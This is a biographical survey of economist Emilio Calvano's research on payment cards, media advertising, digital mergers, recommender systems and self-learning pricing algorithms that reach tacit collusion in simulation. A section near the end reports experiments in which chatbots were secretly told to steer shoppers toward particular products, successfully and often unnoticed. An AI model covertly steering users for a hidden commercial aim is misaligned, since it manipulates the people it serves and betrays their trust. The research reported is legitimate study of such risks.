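# Emilio Calvano: career and research on digital markets and pricing algorithms

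## Training, academic posts and collaborators

Emilio Calvano is an Italian economist and a full professor at Luiss, a private university in Rome. He works in industrial organization, the study of how firms compete and how markets with few sellers work, and most of his research is on digital and media markets. His best-known work is a 2020 paper with Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, in which simulated pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating.

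### Training and posts

Calvano took his first degree, in economics, at Bocconi University in Milan from September 1998 to April 2003, according to the CV on file with the Italian competition authority, AGCM. He then spent five years at the University of Toulouse 1 Capitole, where he completed a master's in mathematical economics and econometrics (2003–04) and a European diploma in advanced quantitative economics (2004–05), then worked on his doctorate from September 2005 to November 2008. The bibliographic index RePEc, in its entry *Emilio Calvano*, dates the doctorate to 2009. It also lists "Destructive Creation", a working paper from his student years that the Stockholm School of Economics issued in 2006. He wrote that paper alone, but nearly everything he has published since has co-authors.

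He was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard from September 2008 to August 2009, then a contract lecturer at Bocconi until August 2013, with a fellowship at IGIER, Bocconi's economic research institute. From September 2013 to March 2016 he was a research fellow at the Centre for Studies in Economics and Finance at the University of Naples Federico II. He moved to the University of Bologna as a researcher in April 2016 and became associate professor there in April 2019. In December 2021 he took up his first full professorship, in economic policy at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, thirteen years after his doctorate and fourteen months after the pricing paper came out in the *American Economic Review*.

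Calvano seems to have moved to Luiss in mid-2024. The latest entry in his Tor Vergata teaching record is microeconomics, in 2023–24 (University of Rome Tor Vergata, *Emilio Calvano*), and the notice for a talk he gave in Berlin on 14 May 2024 still lists him as a Tor Vergata economist (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Seminar*). *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), dated 19 September, lists his affiliation as Luiss. The Max Planck institute's Center for Humans and Machines hosted the Berlin talk, and three of his four co-authors on the paper work there.

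Alongside these jobs, he is associate faculty at the Toulouse School of Economics. Since December 2019 he has also been a research fellow of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a London-based network of economists that released much of his research as working papers before it appeared in journals. In spring 2022 he was a visiting scientist at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, a centre for theoretical computer science. The AGCM CV also lists him as an associate editor of the *Journal of Industrial Economics* and a research affiliate of the Einaudi Institute in Rome. The OECD's *Emilio Calvano*, a speaker biography for a 2026 event, adds a fellowship in CEPR's research and policy network on AI.

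He also does paid advisory work on competition cases. His CV mentions Italian and foreign consulting firms and authorities, without naming clients. One commission, a review of past merger decisions in digital markets for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, is public, and he and five co-authors later turned it into a journal article. His author page at ProMarket, an online magazine on competition policy, is titled *Emilio Calvano* and describes private advice to both public bodies and companies. It also carries an article supporting, in principle, the break-up of Facebook that the US Federal Trade Commission wanted in its case against the company.

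### Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello

Before 2018 Calvano wrote mostly about platforms, with different co-authors: Özlem Bedre-Defolie on payment cards, Susan Athey and Joshua Gans on advertising, Michele Polo on television, and Bruno Jullien on online advertising. His first stable team formed in Bologna, for the work on algorithms.

Giacomo Calzolari works on competition policy, regulation and banking supervision. Like Calvano, he has a doctorate from Toulouse, received in 2001. According to Competition Policy International's *Giacomo Calzolari*, he left Bologna for the European University Institute, near Florence, in September 2018, so he and Calvano overlapped at Bologna for a little under two and a half years. He is also a CEPR fellow and a co-editor of the *International Journal of Industrial Organization*. Vincenzo Denicolò, of the University of Bologna and CEPR, is an industrial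 economist. He and Calzolari had already co-written work on exclusive contracts, in which a buyer commits to a single supplier, and on the discounts that dominant firms offer for a large share of a customer's purchases. Sergio Pastorello, also at Bologna, is an econometrician.

In October 2024, the four taught a three-hour tutorial in Bari at RecSys, a computer science conference on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which products a platform shows to each user. They held the same posts, with Calvano by then at Luiss. In the tutorial's outline, *Economics of Recommender Systems*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024) invite computer scientists and legal scholars as well as economists. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024) followed with a survey for economists, *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*.

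Their joint publications since 2018, with dates from the CV, from RePEc and from the papers themselves, are these:

| Date | Title | Where it appeared | Further authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion | CEPR working paper | |
| August 2019 | Algorithmic Pricing: What Implications for Competition Policy? | *Review of Industrial Organization* | |
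| 2020 | Algorithmic Collusion: A Real Problem for Competition Policy? | *Competition Policy International* | |
| October 2020 | Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion | *American Economic Review* | |
| November 2020 | Protecting Consumers from High Prices Due to AI | *Science* | Joseph Harrington |
| 2021 | Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion | *Oxford Review of Economic Policy* | seven others |
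| 2021 | Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring | *International Journal of Industrial Organization* | |
| 2023 | Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition | CEPR working paper | |
| 2023 | Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious? | *International Journal of Industrial Organization* | |
| 2024 | Economics of Recommender Systems | RecSys conference, Bari | |
| 2024 | Artificial Intelligence Recommendations | *Oxford Review of Economic Policy* | |

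Calvano's new work from 2023 on is about recommendations. (The 2023 article on "genuine or spurious" collusion had circulated earlier as a working paper.) He presented the recommendations paper at a Toulouse seminar on 8 June 2026, three years after its first version, under the title *AI, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition*.

### The AI-COMP grant

Calvano's project "Artificial Intelligence and Competition" (AI-COMP) combines his research on pricing and recommendations. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's main funder of basic research, funds it through an Advanced Grant, which is reserved for established researchers. According to his Luiss staff page, *Emilio Calvano*, the grant was awarded in 2023 and is worth 1.9 million euros.

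Calvano won the ERC grant while still at Tor Vergata. UNICA (2023), a network of universities in European capitals, listed Tor Vergata as his university when it announced the result on 3 April 2023. The ERC made 218 such awards in the round, worth 544 million euros, so his was somewhat smaller than the average of about 2.5 million. The host is now Luiss, which describes AI-COMP as a five-year project. The project was still running in 2026. Luiss' *Collaboration Agreement on AI-COMP*, a call for administrative support, offers a contract until 31 December of that year.

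The proposal, in the European Commission's research database CORDIS, describes three projects on two kinds of algorithm. One kind sets prices for online merchants. When several merchants in the same market use such tools, the algorithms react to one another, and Calvano is concerned that they can learn together to avoid competing. He wants to know how they learn this, because a regulator who understood the process would have a better idea of where to intervene.

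The other kind is the recommender system, which Amazon, for example, uses to order its search results. The proposal leaves open whether these systems help or harm competition. Asking whether shoppers find better matches is easier if products and prices are held fixed, but AI-COMP is meant to account for sellers' responses too. A firm that knows how an algorithm picks products may change its price or redesign what it sells, and some firms may enter or leave the market.

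Economists generally put a simplified stand-in for an algorithm into a model and solve the model on paper. Calvano proposed instead to take up-to-date algorithms from the computer science literature and study what they do in a simulated market. The results are less general than a theorem, which holds wherever its assumptions do, because a finding about one algorithm in one simulated market may not apply to other algorithms or markets.

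AI-COMP is Calvano's own grant, though his co-authors share much of the research. In the 2024 survey, Calvano and colleagues credit the grant to him alone, while Denicolò and Pastorello acknowledge a separate Italian programme on AI. Calvano and Denicolò each led a research unit in a national project under Francesco Decarolis of Bocconi, which ran from September 2023 to September 2025. According to IGIER's *Algorithms and economic choices*, the plan was to build simplified but realistic recommender systems and experiment on them, following the approach of the 2020 pricing paper.

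### Prices, collusion and learning

Industrial organization is largely about markets where each seller is big enough to affect the others. A wheat farmer can take the market price as given, but an airline with one rival on a route can't, because its best fare depends on what the rival charges.

An invented example illustrates the prices that matter in Calvano's work. Two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. If a firm charges *p* euros and its rival charges *r*, the firm sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units, so it sells fewer when it raises its own price and more when its rival does. If both charge 4 euros, each sells 8 units and earns 32 euros, and neither can earn more by changing its price alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and the price of 4 euros is the **competitive price**. It is well above cost even without collusion, because the products differ and a firm that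 charges slightly more than its rival keeps some of its customers.

If both firms charge 6 euros, each sells 6 units and earns 36 euros. Their combined 72 euros is the most they can earn together, so a single owner of both firms would choose this price, called the **monopoly price**. Any price above 4 euros is **supracompetitive**, whatever the reason for it.

When both firms charge 6, each is tempted to undercut the other. A firm that drops to 4.50 while its rival stays at 6 sells 9 units and earns 40.50. If the market opened only once, the firms wouldn't keep the price at 6. In a market that opens every day, the rival can respond to the cut by going back to 4 and staying there. The firm that undercut then gains 4.50 euros once and loses 4 euros on every later day. Undercutting doesn't pay if the firm values a euro tomorrow at about 53 cents or more today.

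This is **tacit collusion**, in which prices stay high without any agreement or communication, because each firm expects its rival to punish a price cut. Two firms might also charge 6 because neither has ever tried 4.50. That would not be collusion, since no threat keeps the price up, but an outsider who saw only the prices could not tell the difference.

**Reinforcement learning** lets a program find a good course of action by trial and error. The programmer supplies a set of possible actions and a measure of reward. For a pricing program, these would be a list of prices and the profit from each sale. The program tries a price, records the profit, and updates its estimate of how good that price is in that situation. It mostly picks the price that looks best so far, but it also has to experiment, because early bad luck can make a good price look poor. The programmer doesn't have to supply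 a theory of the market or specify what rivals want or how to treat them.

Calvano's earlier research depends on a different idea, the **two-sided market**, in which a platform serves two groups that need each other. Shops accept a payment card because their customers carry it, and customers carry it because shops accept it. The card company sets a price for each group, and each price affects demand on both sides. It may benefit from charging cardholders nothing, or even paying them rewards, and collecting its money from the shops. Free-to-air television channels similarly charge advertisers but not viewers. Comparing one side's price with the cost of serving that side can be badly misleading here, although it is a natural first check for market power in an ordinary market. A free card doesn't prove that the company lacks market power, and a high fee to shops may partly cover the cost of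 attracting customers who carry the card.

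## Research on platforms: models, merger reviews, simulations and an experiment

In a two-sided market, it can be normal for a card to be free to its holder while shops pay a high fee, so an economist who calls that fee excessive needs a benchmark. A formal model can provide one. The economist specifies what each party wants and knows, works out which fees a profit-seeking network would choose, and compares them with the fees that would bring the greatest total benefit. The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumptions, and it usually shows whether fees are too high or too low, but not by how much.

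### Card fees

Bedre-Defolie and Calvano (2013), in *Pricing Payment Cards*, applied this method to networks such as Visa. US shops at the time paid on average 1.8% of each card transaction, while some cardholders received cashback of up to 5%. The interchange fee, which the shop's bank pays to the cardholder's bank on every transaction, funds these rewards.

In the model, the network first sets the interchange fee, and the banks then set their own charges. A cardholder pays an annual fee plus a fee for each payment, which is negative if she earns rewards. A shop pays a fee for each payment it receives. Next, consumers decide whether to get the card and shops decide whether to accept it. A cardholder learns how convenient the card is for a particular purchase only at the till, and she then chooses between card and cash. But a shop that has agreed to accept the card can't refuse it for an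 individual sale or charge customers more for using it.

In the basic version, competition forces the shops' banks to charge what a payment costs them. The cardholder's bank has no competitor, but it also charges only its cost for each payment and makes its profit on the annual fee. An extra 10 cents of interchange therefore costs the shop 10 cents and saves the cardholder 10 cents.

Suppose the interchange fee rises by 10 cents per payment, and a bank passes the increase on to a cardholder through a lower charge per payment. If she makes 100 card payments a year, the change is worth at least 10 euros a year to her, so the bank can add 10 euros to her annual fee without losing her. Shops lose 10 euros, but no bank shares that loss. The network loses when shops stop accepting the card, because the card is then worth less to its holders, and at some point this makes a further increase unprofitable.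 It loses nothing when shops keep accepting the card and pay more. A regulator who counted those shops' losses would set a lower interchange fee. Bedre-Defolie and Calvano prove that, under their assumptions, cardholders always pay too little per payment and shops too much. In earlier models, either side could pay too much or too little, depending on costs and preferences.

Competition between networks doesn't solve the problem if people carry one card and shops accept several, since the networks then compete for cardholders. Surcharges would solve it if shops could add the fee to the bill at no cost to themselves, because shoppers would then take the fee into account. But few shops add surcharges even where they are allowed. Australia allowed them in 2003, and by 2007 some 95% of small merchants and 86% of large ones had never used them. The proof is weaker if the people who most want a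 card also benefit most from using it, which seems likely. The annual fee then captures less of what cardholders gain, and the proof requires a limit on how closely wanting a card is related to benefiting from its use.

The paper supports capping interchange fees, but not with the widely used caps based on banks' costs. The right level depends on how much shops and shoppers gain from card payments, which is hard to observe. Wang (2022), in *Payment Network Competition*, later estimated a different model with US data and found that consumers were sensitive to rewards and merchants insensitive to fees. Competition between networks raised both fees and rewards while lowering total welfare. This is consistent with the 2013 paper's conclusion that more competition won't lower merchants' fees, though it doesn't directly test the proof.

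### Advertising to readers who switch

Athey, Calvano and Gans (2018), in *The Impact of Consumer Multi-homing on Advertising Markets and Media Competition*, modelled news sites that sell their readers' attention to advertisers. Their model holds total attention fixed and varies only how readers divide it, whereas some observers had blamed the web's endless supply of advertising space for the 47% fall in US newspapers' advertising revenue between 2005 and 2009.

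In a simple example, two news sites have two pages each, and 100 readers each have time for two pages. An advertiser buys a slot on one page of each site. If 50 readers are loyal to each site and read both of its pages, the two slots reach all 100 people. If every reader instead visits both sites and opens one page on each at random, 50 people still see each slot on average, but 25 see both and 25 see neither, so the advertiser pays for 100 views and reaches 75 people.

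If a view costs 1 euro, the first slot reaches 50 people for 50 euros. The second costs another 50 euros and reaches only 25 new people, at 2 euros each. An advertiser who values a new reader at 1.50 euros would buy both slots if readers were loyal, but buys only one when they switch. When many advertisers do the same, demand for slots falls, and so does the price of a slot. In the basic model, with a share *s* of readers switching, the price is 2(2 − *s*)/(4 − *s*) times its level with only loyal readers. The price is 14% lower if half of all readers switch and a third lower if they all do.

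Those percentages come from the model and are not estimates of what happened to newspapers. The model holds advertising space fixed to get them. If the sites choose how much space to sell and at least four ninths of readers switch, each offers a third more space than it would with only loyal readers, and prices fall further.

The model can also explain why large outlets charge more per view, which was hard to explain with older theories. An advertiser can reach many people on one large site without paying for duplicates. For the same reason, switching favours a site such as Facebook that reaches nearly everyone briefly, and gives sites less reason to offer deep content that holds a reader for longer. These results depend on sites being unable to recognise the same person across devices. The model also leaves out better targeting, which could push prices up.

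Calvano co-wrote two other models of media competition. In *Either or both competition* (Ambrus, Calvano and Reisinger, 2016), consumers can also use several outlets, but in this model prices fall because outlets compete to sell advertisers access to the viewers they share. Each outlet therefore has a reason to care who its viewers are, as well as how many it has. *Strategic Differentiation by Business Models* (Calvano and Polo, 2020) is about television, where channels can differ by being free to air or charging viewers.

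### Past mergers and the Facebook break-up

Calvano and five co-authors wrote a report on past digital mergers for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA commissioned it from the Italian consultancy Lear in October 2018, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *CMA publishes digital merger retrospective and calls for views* (2019). The commission covered four decisions in which UK authorities had cleared a digital merger, as the CMA's *Assessment of merger control decisions in digital markets* (2019) explains.

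Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues (2019), in *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets*, reviewed Facebook's purchase of Instagram, Google's purchase of the navigation app Waze and Amazon's purchase of The Book Depository. They also reviewed, in a single chapter, Priceline's purchase of Kayak and Expedia's purchase of Trivago, both travel comparison sites. Calvano took no part in assessing the Instagram deal. For each case, the team asked whether the decision had been reasonable given the evidence available at the time, and whether the market had got worse afterwards. To answer the second question, they used data such as advertising revenue per user on social networks, Amazon's book prices, and how often the hotel offer that Kayak displayed most prominently was also the cheapest.

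They also counted the companies that Google (168), Facebook (71) and Amazon (60) had bought between 2008 and 2018. Most sold something that complemented the buyer's own products. Nearly 60% were four years old or younger, and the median age of Facebook's targets was two and a half years. It is hard to tell whether a company that young would have become a serious competitor.

Argentesi and her co-authors feared that authorities had worried too much about blocking harmless mergers, relative to the risk of clearing harmful ones. When one firm holds most of a market because users want to be where other users are, the main check on it is the threat of being replaced. A merger that removes a possible successor may therefore do more damage than one that removes one of several rivals in an ordinary market.

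According to *CMA invites views on digital mergers*, a summary by another law firm, Slaughter and May, the report found possible gaps in the authorities' analysis of the cases but no clear harm to competition as a result, and it pointed to some significant benefits. The CMA asked for views on updating its merger guidelines the day it published the report, and Simmons & Simmons saw a new willingness to consider more speculative theories of harm. A 2023 paper for the OECD lists the report among studies from a period of growing agreement that authorities had intervened too little in digital markets.

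Finding no clear harm doesn't show that the mergers were harmless, because nobody can observe what Instagram would have become on its own or under another owner. In *Merger Policy in Digital Markets*, the academic version, Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues (2019) relied partly on industry reports and interviews to judge how far the mergers explained what followed. The paper covers only the Instagram and Waze cases in detail and uses none of the confidential documents the CMA had shared with the team.

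Calvano took a firmer position in a ProMarket article on the US case against Facebook. His argument, summed up in the title, is that a break-up can be feasible, efficient and, in the end, good for consumers. He supported a break-up in principle, but with a reservation. The merger review doesn't establish this view of what a court should do.

### Recommendations in a simulated market

Recommender systems are useful because tastes and products follow patterns. For example, people who agreed about ten films will probably agree about an eleventh. Economic models of shopping usually leave these patterns out because including them makes the mathematics too hard, so Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello used simulations instead.

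In *Artificial Intelligence Algorithmic Recommendation and Competition*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2025) simulate a market in which each product has a list of characteristics and each shopper has a list of preferences for those characteristics. The two lists and a random element determine how much a shopper would like a product. The recommendation algorithm receives noisy ratings for only about 1.2% of the possible shopper-product pairs, a figure chosen to resemble data from Netflix. It uses these ratings to estimate both lists, predicts the missing ratings and recommends to each shopper the product with the highest predicted rating.

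The researchers then compare shopping with and without recommendations. Without them, a shopper inspects products in random order, pays a small cost for each inspection, and stops when she finds one that is good enough. With recommendations, she looks at the suggested product first and either buys it or starts searching. The researchers run each version of the market 100 times.

At first, prices stay fixed. The table gives the effects for markets where products differ in taste (people prefer different ones), in quality (everyone agrees which is better), or both. The concentration index is the sum of the squared market shares.

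| Change due to recommendations | Taste only | Taste and quality | Quality only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration index | +100% | +215% | +153% |
| Market share of central products | +21% | +141% | +72% |
| Market share of peripheral products | −21% | −16% | −38% |
| Consumers' net benefit, prices fixed | +1.2% | +2.7% | +5.8% |

The recommendations shift sales towards mainstream products. A common explanation is a feedback loop, in which popular products get recommended, collect more ratings and get recommended again. The team tested this by letting earlier recommendations generate the ratings, which made little difference. They attributed most of the shift to the algorithm's estimation errors. With so few ratings per person, the algorithm probably misses much of what makes someone's taste unusual.

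When sellers can choose their prices, recommendations raise them by about 15% if products differ only in taste and by 7% if they differ only in quality. Calvano and his coauthors give a maximum of 16% in their survey. A shopper who arrives through a good recommendation likes the product more than a random visitor would, so the seller can charge more. A price cut also wins fewer new customers, because the algorithm has sent most other shoppers to other products and they have little reason to keep looking. These effects raise the competitive price without any collusion.

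Higher prices cancel out most of what shoppers gain from better matches and less searching. The net effect on consumers ranges from a loss of about 1% to a gain of about 4%, with the losses in markets where the differences between products are mainly a matter of taste. More data makes recommendations more accurate but also raises prices further. Consumers benefit at first, while matches are improving quickly, but beyond some point the price increases outweigh further improvements. Calvano and colleagues also tested a rule that replaces personal recommendations with the same recommendations for everyone. Prices fell, but matches became so much worse that consumers lost overall.

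A platform may also earn more from one seller and steer users to its product when another would suit them better. This lowers prices. The favoured seller gets visitors who like its product less, so it cuts its price to keep them, and its rivals cut theirs in response. Too much manipulation therefore hurts even the favoured seller. The most profitable rate was at most 32% of the users whom the platform could misdirect. Consumers still lose, because the harm from poorer matches outweighs the savings from lower prices. The authors see manipulation mainly as a way to harm competing sellers rather than to overcharge shoppers.

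The price result depends on the team's assumption that recommendations are independent of price, so a seller can't win more of them by charging less. A platform that favoured cheap products would give sellers a reason to cut prices, but the 2025 slides list this case only as an extension. Calzolari and colleagues cite other recent theory in which giving shoppers information before they search lowers prices, but that work assumes that one person's tastes reveal nothing about another's. It isn't clear which effect would dominate on a real platform.

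The project's emphasis has changed over time. The title of an early version, *Product Recommendations and Market Concentration* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2022), mentioned only concentration. The 2023 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Recommendations, and Competition* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues), added cautiously that recommender systems "can" raise prices, and described better matching as good for competition. In the abstract for a June 2026 seminar at the Toulouse School of Economics, the systems "lead to" higher concentration and prices than individual search does, and better matching is simply good for shoppers. Both the 2023 paper and the 2026 abstract conclude that consumers probably gain overall and that more data may reduce the gain.

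### A shopping assistant with a hidden aim

The simulated shoppers follow rules that the researchers wrote. Calvano also joined a chatbot experiment to find out how real people respond to a biased recommendation. In January 2024 Werner and colleagues recruited 601 people in the UK through an online platform and kept 528 who passed attention checks and other controls. Each had ten minutes to discuss two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then chose one for a hypothetical purchase. The researchers offered a chance of a bonus for answering questions about the books, to encourage real conversations.

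They secretly told the assistant to favour one of the novels, chosen at random for each participant, and to do so subtly and without lying. One participant said they liked fantasy and crime. The assistant said that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy, but then praised the reader's openness to new genres and recommended *Norwegian Wood*.

Werner and colleagues compared the two groups and estimated that about 36% of participants would have switched books if the assistant had pushed the other one. Participants also rated the favoured book 19% more attractive. When asked afterwards, 61% correctly said that the assistant had tried to influence them. The steering still worked on those who noticed, though perhaps somewhat less than on those who didn't.

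The random assignment is strong evidence that the assistant changed people's choices. It is less clear how well the assistant hid its aim. The instructions had told participants that it worked for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and the researchers paid for correct answers about steering, so ordinary shoppers might notice less. No group talked to a neutral assistant, which some people might also have suspected. Without that group, the 36% measures only the difference between steering people in opposite directions, and the effect of steering them one way compared with honest advice must be smaller. The two novels were also deliberately similar, by the same author and at about the same price, so few people had a strong preference to overcome.

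The authors wanted regulators to act before such assistants became common. They suggested guidance on hidden advertising in chatbots, like the US Federal Trade Commission's 2002 letter on search engines. They also suggested audits and possibly a ban on talking toys that advertise to children.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports similar results on a larger scale, from two studies with 2,012 participants and five newer models in a more realistic online shop. It also includes the comparison with ordinary search placement that the 2024 experiment lacked. Chatbots told to persuade were highly effective at moving people towards sponsored products, and only 22.3% of the participants who talked to one reported any bias. "Sponsored" labels didn't seem to help much. The researchers suspect that people noticed the label on the product but didn't connect it with the chatbot's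 arguments.

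## Simulations of pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Before they simulated recommendations, Calvano and his three regular co-authors simulated pricing programs that learn by trial and error, to see whether they would arrive at tacit collusion on their own (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*). Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, and collusion is hard to recognise from market prices alone. Theory was also of little help, because each program's environment keeps changing as its competitor learns, and the resulting mathematics seemed too complex to solve on paper. In a simulation, the researchers choose the costs and the demand, so they know the competitive price. They can also look up what each program would do in situations that never arise.

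Others had run such simulations before. In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak let Q-learning programs decide how much to produce. The programs produced less than competing firms should, which raised prices, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But output fell even further when the programs were short-sighted and had no memory. A program without memory can't punish a rival for past behaviour, so the high prices may only mean that the programs failed to find the most profitable choice.

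Calvano and colleagues therefore examined the programs' strategies as well as their prices. A firm would probably soon discard software that missed easy profits, but software that keeps prices high because undercutting is unprofitable could stay in use and would worry competition authorities more.

### The market

Two firms each sell one product, and customers can also buy neither. Demand follows the logit formula, which economists often use to study real industries. Each product has a score that rises with its quality *a* and falls with its price *p*. A firm's sales are its score divided by the sum of all the scores:

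*A*₁ = exp((*a* − *p*₁)/μ)

*q*₁ = *A*₁ / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₀)

*A*₀ is the score for buying neither product. The number μ measures how different the two products are, and when it is small, a slight price difference makes many customers switch. In the main version, quality is 2, each unit costs 1 to make, μ is 0.25 and buying neither has a value of 0, so *A*₀ equals 1.

With these numbers, the competitive price is about 1.47, and each firm sells 0.47 units per potential customer and earns about 0.223. At the monopoly price of about 1.93, each firm sells 0.36 units but earns about 0.338. The share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%.

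The programs choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, a range that runs from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Both firms set their prices at the same time in every period. Each program remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, or states.

### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table with one entry for each price in each state, 3,375 in all. The entry *Q*(*s*, *p*) is the program's estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging price *p* in state *s* and choosing the best-looking prices afterwards. After each period, the program updates the entry for the price it has just charged and leaves the rest of the table alone:

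new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α × [π + δ × max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)]

Here π is the profit the firm just earned, and *s*′ is the new state, made up of the two prices just charged. The last term is the highest entry for any price *p*′ in the new state. The discount factor δ is 0.95, so a euro of profit in the next period counts as 95 cents today. The learning rate α sets how far one new observation moves the old estimate.

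Suppose an entry is 6.00, the firm earns 0.32, and the highest entry in the new state is 6.20. The new estimate is 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.21. With a learning rate of 0.15, the entry rises to about 6.03. A much higher rate would overwrite earlier experience too quickly.

The program doesn't contain the demand formula or any instruction to cooperate. To experiment, it picks a price at random in period *t* with probability

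ε = exp(−β*t*)

and otherwise charges the price with the highest entry. Calvano and colleagues mostly used a β of 0.000004. The program then chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million. Each program's experiments also make learning harder for the other, which can't tell a random price from a deliberate one.

A session ended when the price with the highest estimated value in each state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in both programs' tables. No theorem guarantees that two Q-learning programs will settle in this way, but they did in nearly all sessions.

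The team chose Q-learning because it is popular among computer scientists and has few settings, each with a clear economic meaning. It also shares its basic design with the more advanced programs that mastered Go and chess. But Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) reviewed the later research in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* and found little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in actual pricing.

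### Prices and profits

The team measured success by the **profit gain**, written Δ:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

In this formula, π is the average profit per firm once the programs have settled, πᴺ is the competitive profit and πᴹ is the monopoly profit. The gain is 0 when the average profit is 0.223 and 100% when it is 0.338. At a gain of 85%, the average profit is about 0.223 + 0.85 × 0.115, or 0.32.

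Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of α and β and ran 1,000 sessions for each. The average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination, so the result doesn't depend on choosing particular settings. They then studied one combination closely, with α at 0.15 and β at 0.000004, where the average gain was 85%.

In 28% of these sessions, both firms ended up charging the same constant price, and in 37% the two firms settled on different constant prices. In the remaining sessions prices cycled, usually repeating every two periods.

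Because a finished program is a table, the researchers could calculate the best possible reply to it and compare that with what its rival did. In about half of the sessions, both programs played best replies in the states that occurred once prices had settled, which is a Nash equilibrium on the path of play. Across all sessions, the average loss from imperfect replies was 0.2% of profit. The programs very rarely played best replies in all 225 states, which isn't surprising, since they had visited many of those states only by chance. Even there, the average loss was below 2%.

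Gains were low in markets where collusion shouldn't work. When δ was 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little, the gain fell to 16%. The price list could account for most of that, because it doesn't include the exact competitive price, and rounding up to the next available price gives a gain of about 12%. Programs without memory also made only modest gains. These checks mostly resolve the doubt about Waltman and Kaymak's result, but the gain rose slightly when δ fell below 0.35, which the authors attribute to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

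They also changed the market in several ways, one at a time:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms (main version) | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's costs are half the other's | 76% |
| Random changes in demand | 80%, or 70% when the changes are larger |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |
| Identical products | above 77% |

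Gains fall with more firms partly because the programs learn less well as the table grows, to about 50,000 entries with three firms and more than 750,000 with four. With more experimentation, three firms reached gains of almost 75%. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was rare among three sellers and almost unknown among four, although some later experiments found levels similar to those of the programs.

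### Forcing a price cut

To find out why neither firm undercuts the other, the researchers forced one program in each trained pair to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their tables again.

When both programs had settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78. At that price, each firm earns about 0.32 per period by the demand formula. A firm forced to cut its price to 1.62 earns about 0.35 for one period. In the next period, its rival cuts by about 13% on average, to 1.54, the first firm drops to about 1.55, and each earns about 0.25. One period of this price war costs the first firm roughly twice what it gained, and prices usually take five to seven periods to recover. Over the whole episode, the cut lowers the firm's discounted profits by about 3%. Across all sessions, more than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

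When the researchers forced one program to cut its price slightly, from 1.78 to 1.74, both programs dropped their prices to about 1.55 in the next period. Prices should have risen if the market were simply returning to its resting point, so Calvano and colleagues interpreted the further fall as a sign of punishment. Economists have since disputed how much this forced-deviation test proves.

Textbook models often assume that firms respond to a single price cut by ending cooperation for good. The programs never learned this strategy, probably because a random experiment by either one would have set off a price war that neither could easily end. Prices also stayed above the competitive level during the punishment. In 92% of the sessions, the programs returned to their usual prices from any of the 225 states.

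### Slow learning and new rivals

The authors called the paper a proof of concept, and their largest reservation was how long the programs took to learn. The programs needed from about 400,000 to several million periods to converge, depending on how much they experimented. A session of 850,000 periods would last 97 years if prices changed every hour, and eight years if they changed every five minutes. But profits start rising above the competitive level much earlier. Firms could also train their software in a simulation before using it, since a session takes only a few seconds of computing time.

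Advance training is less useful if a program has learned to cooperate with only one particular rival. To test this, the team split up the trained pairs and matched each program with a new partner. They turned off random experiments but let the programs keep updating their tables. The average gain initially fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of the coordination had been specific to the old pair. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its original level, and the programs settled in less than a tenth of the original time, though even a tenth can mean tens of thousands of periods. When the team turned experimentation back on, the gain returned to its original level.

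Calvano and colleagues suggested that more advanced algorithms might learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested this in the same two-firm market with soft actor-critic, a method that uses one neural network to estimate the value of each price and another to choose prices. Each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices, whereas Q-learning updates a single estimate.

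These programs needed only about 50,000 periods, which is still about six years at one period an hour, but they were much less successful. The average gain was about 30%, less than two firms would earn by picking prices at random from the allowed range. Only 36% of the forced price cuts were unprofitable, although the profitable ones typically gained just hundredths of a percent. Another method that Frick tried reached gains above 80% in around 5,000 periods, but its programs charged high prices whatever the rival did. Frick didn't find a method that reliably combined fast learning and high prices with punishment.

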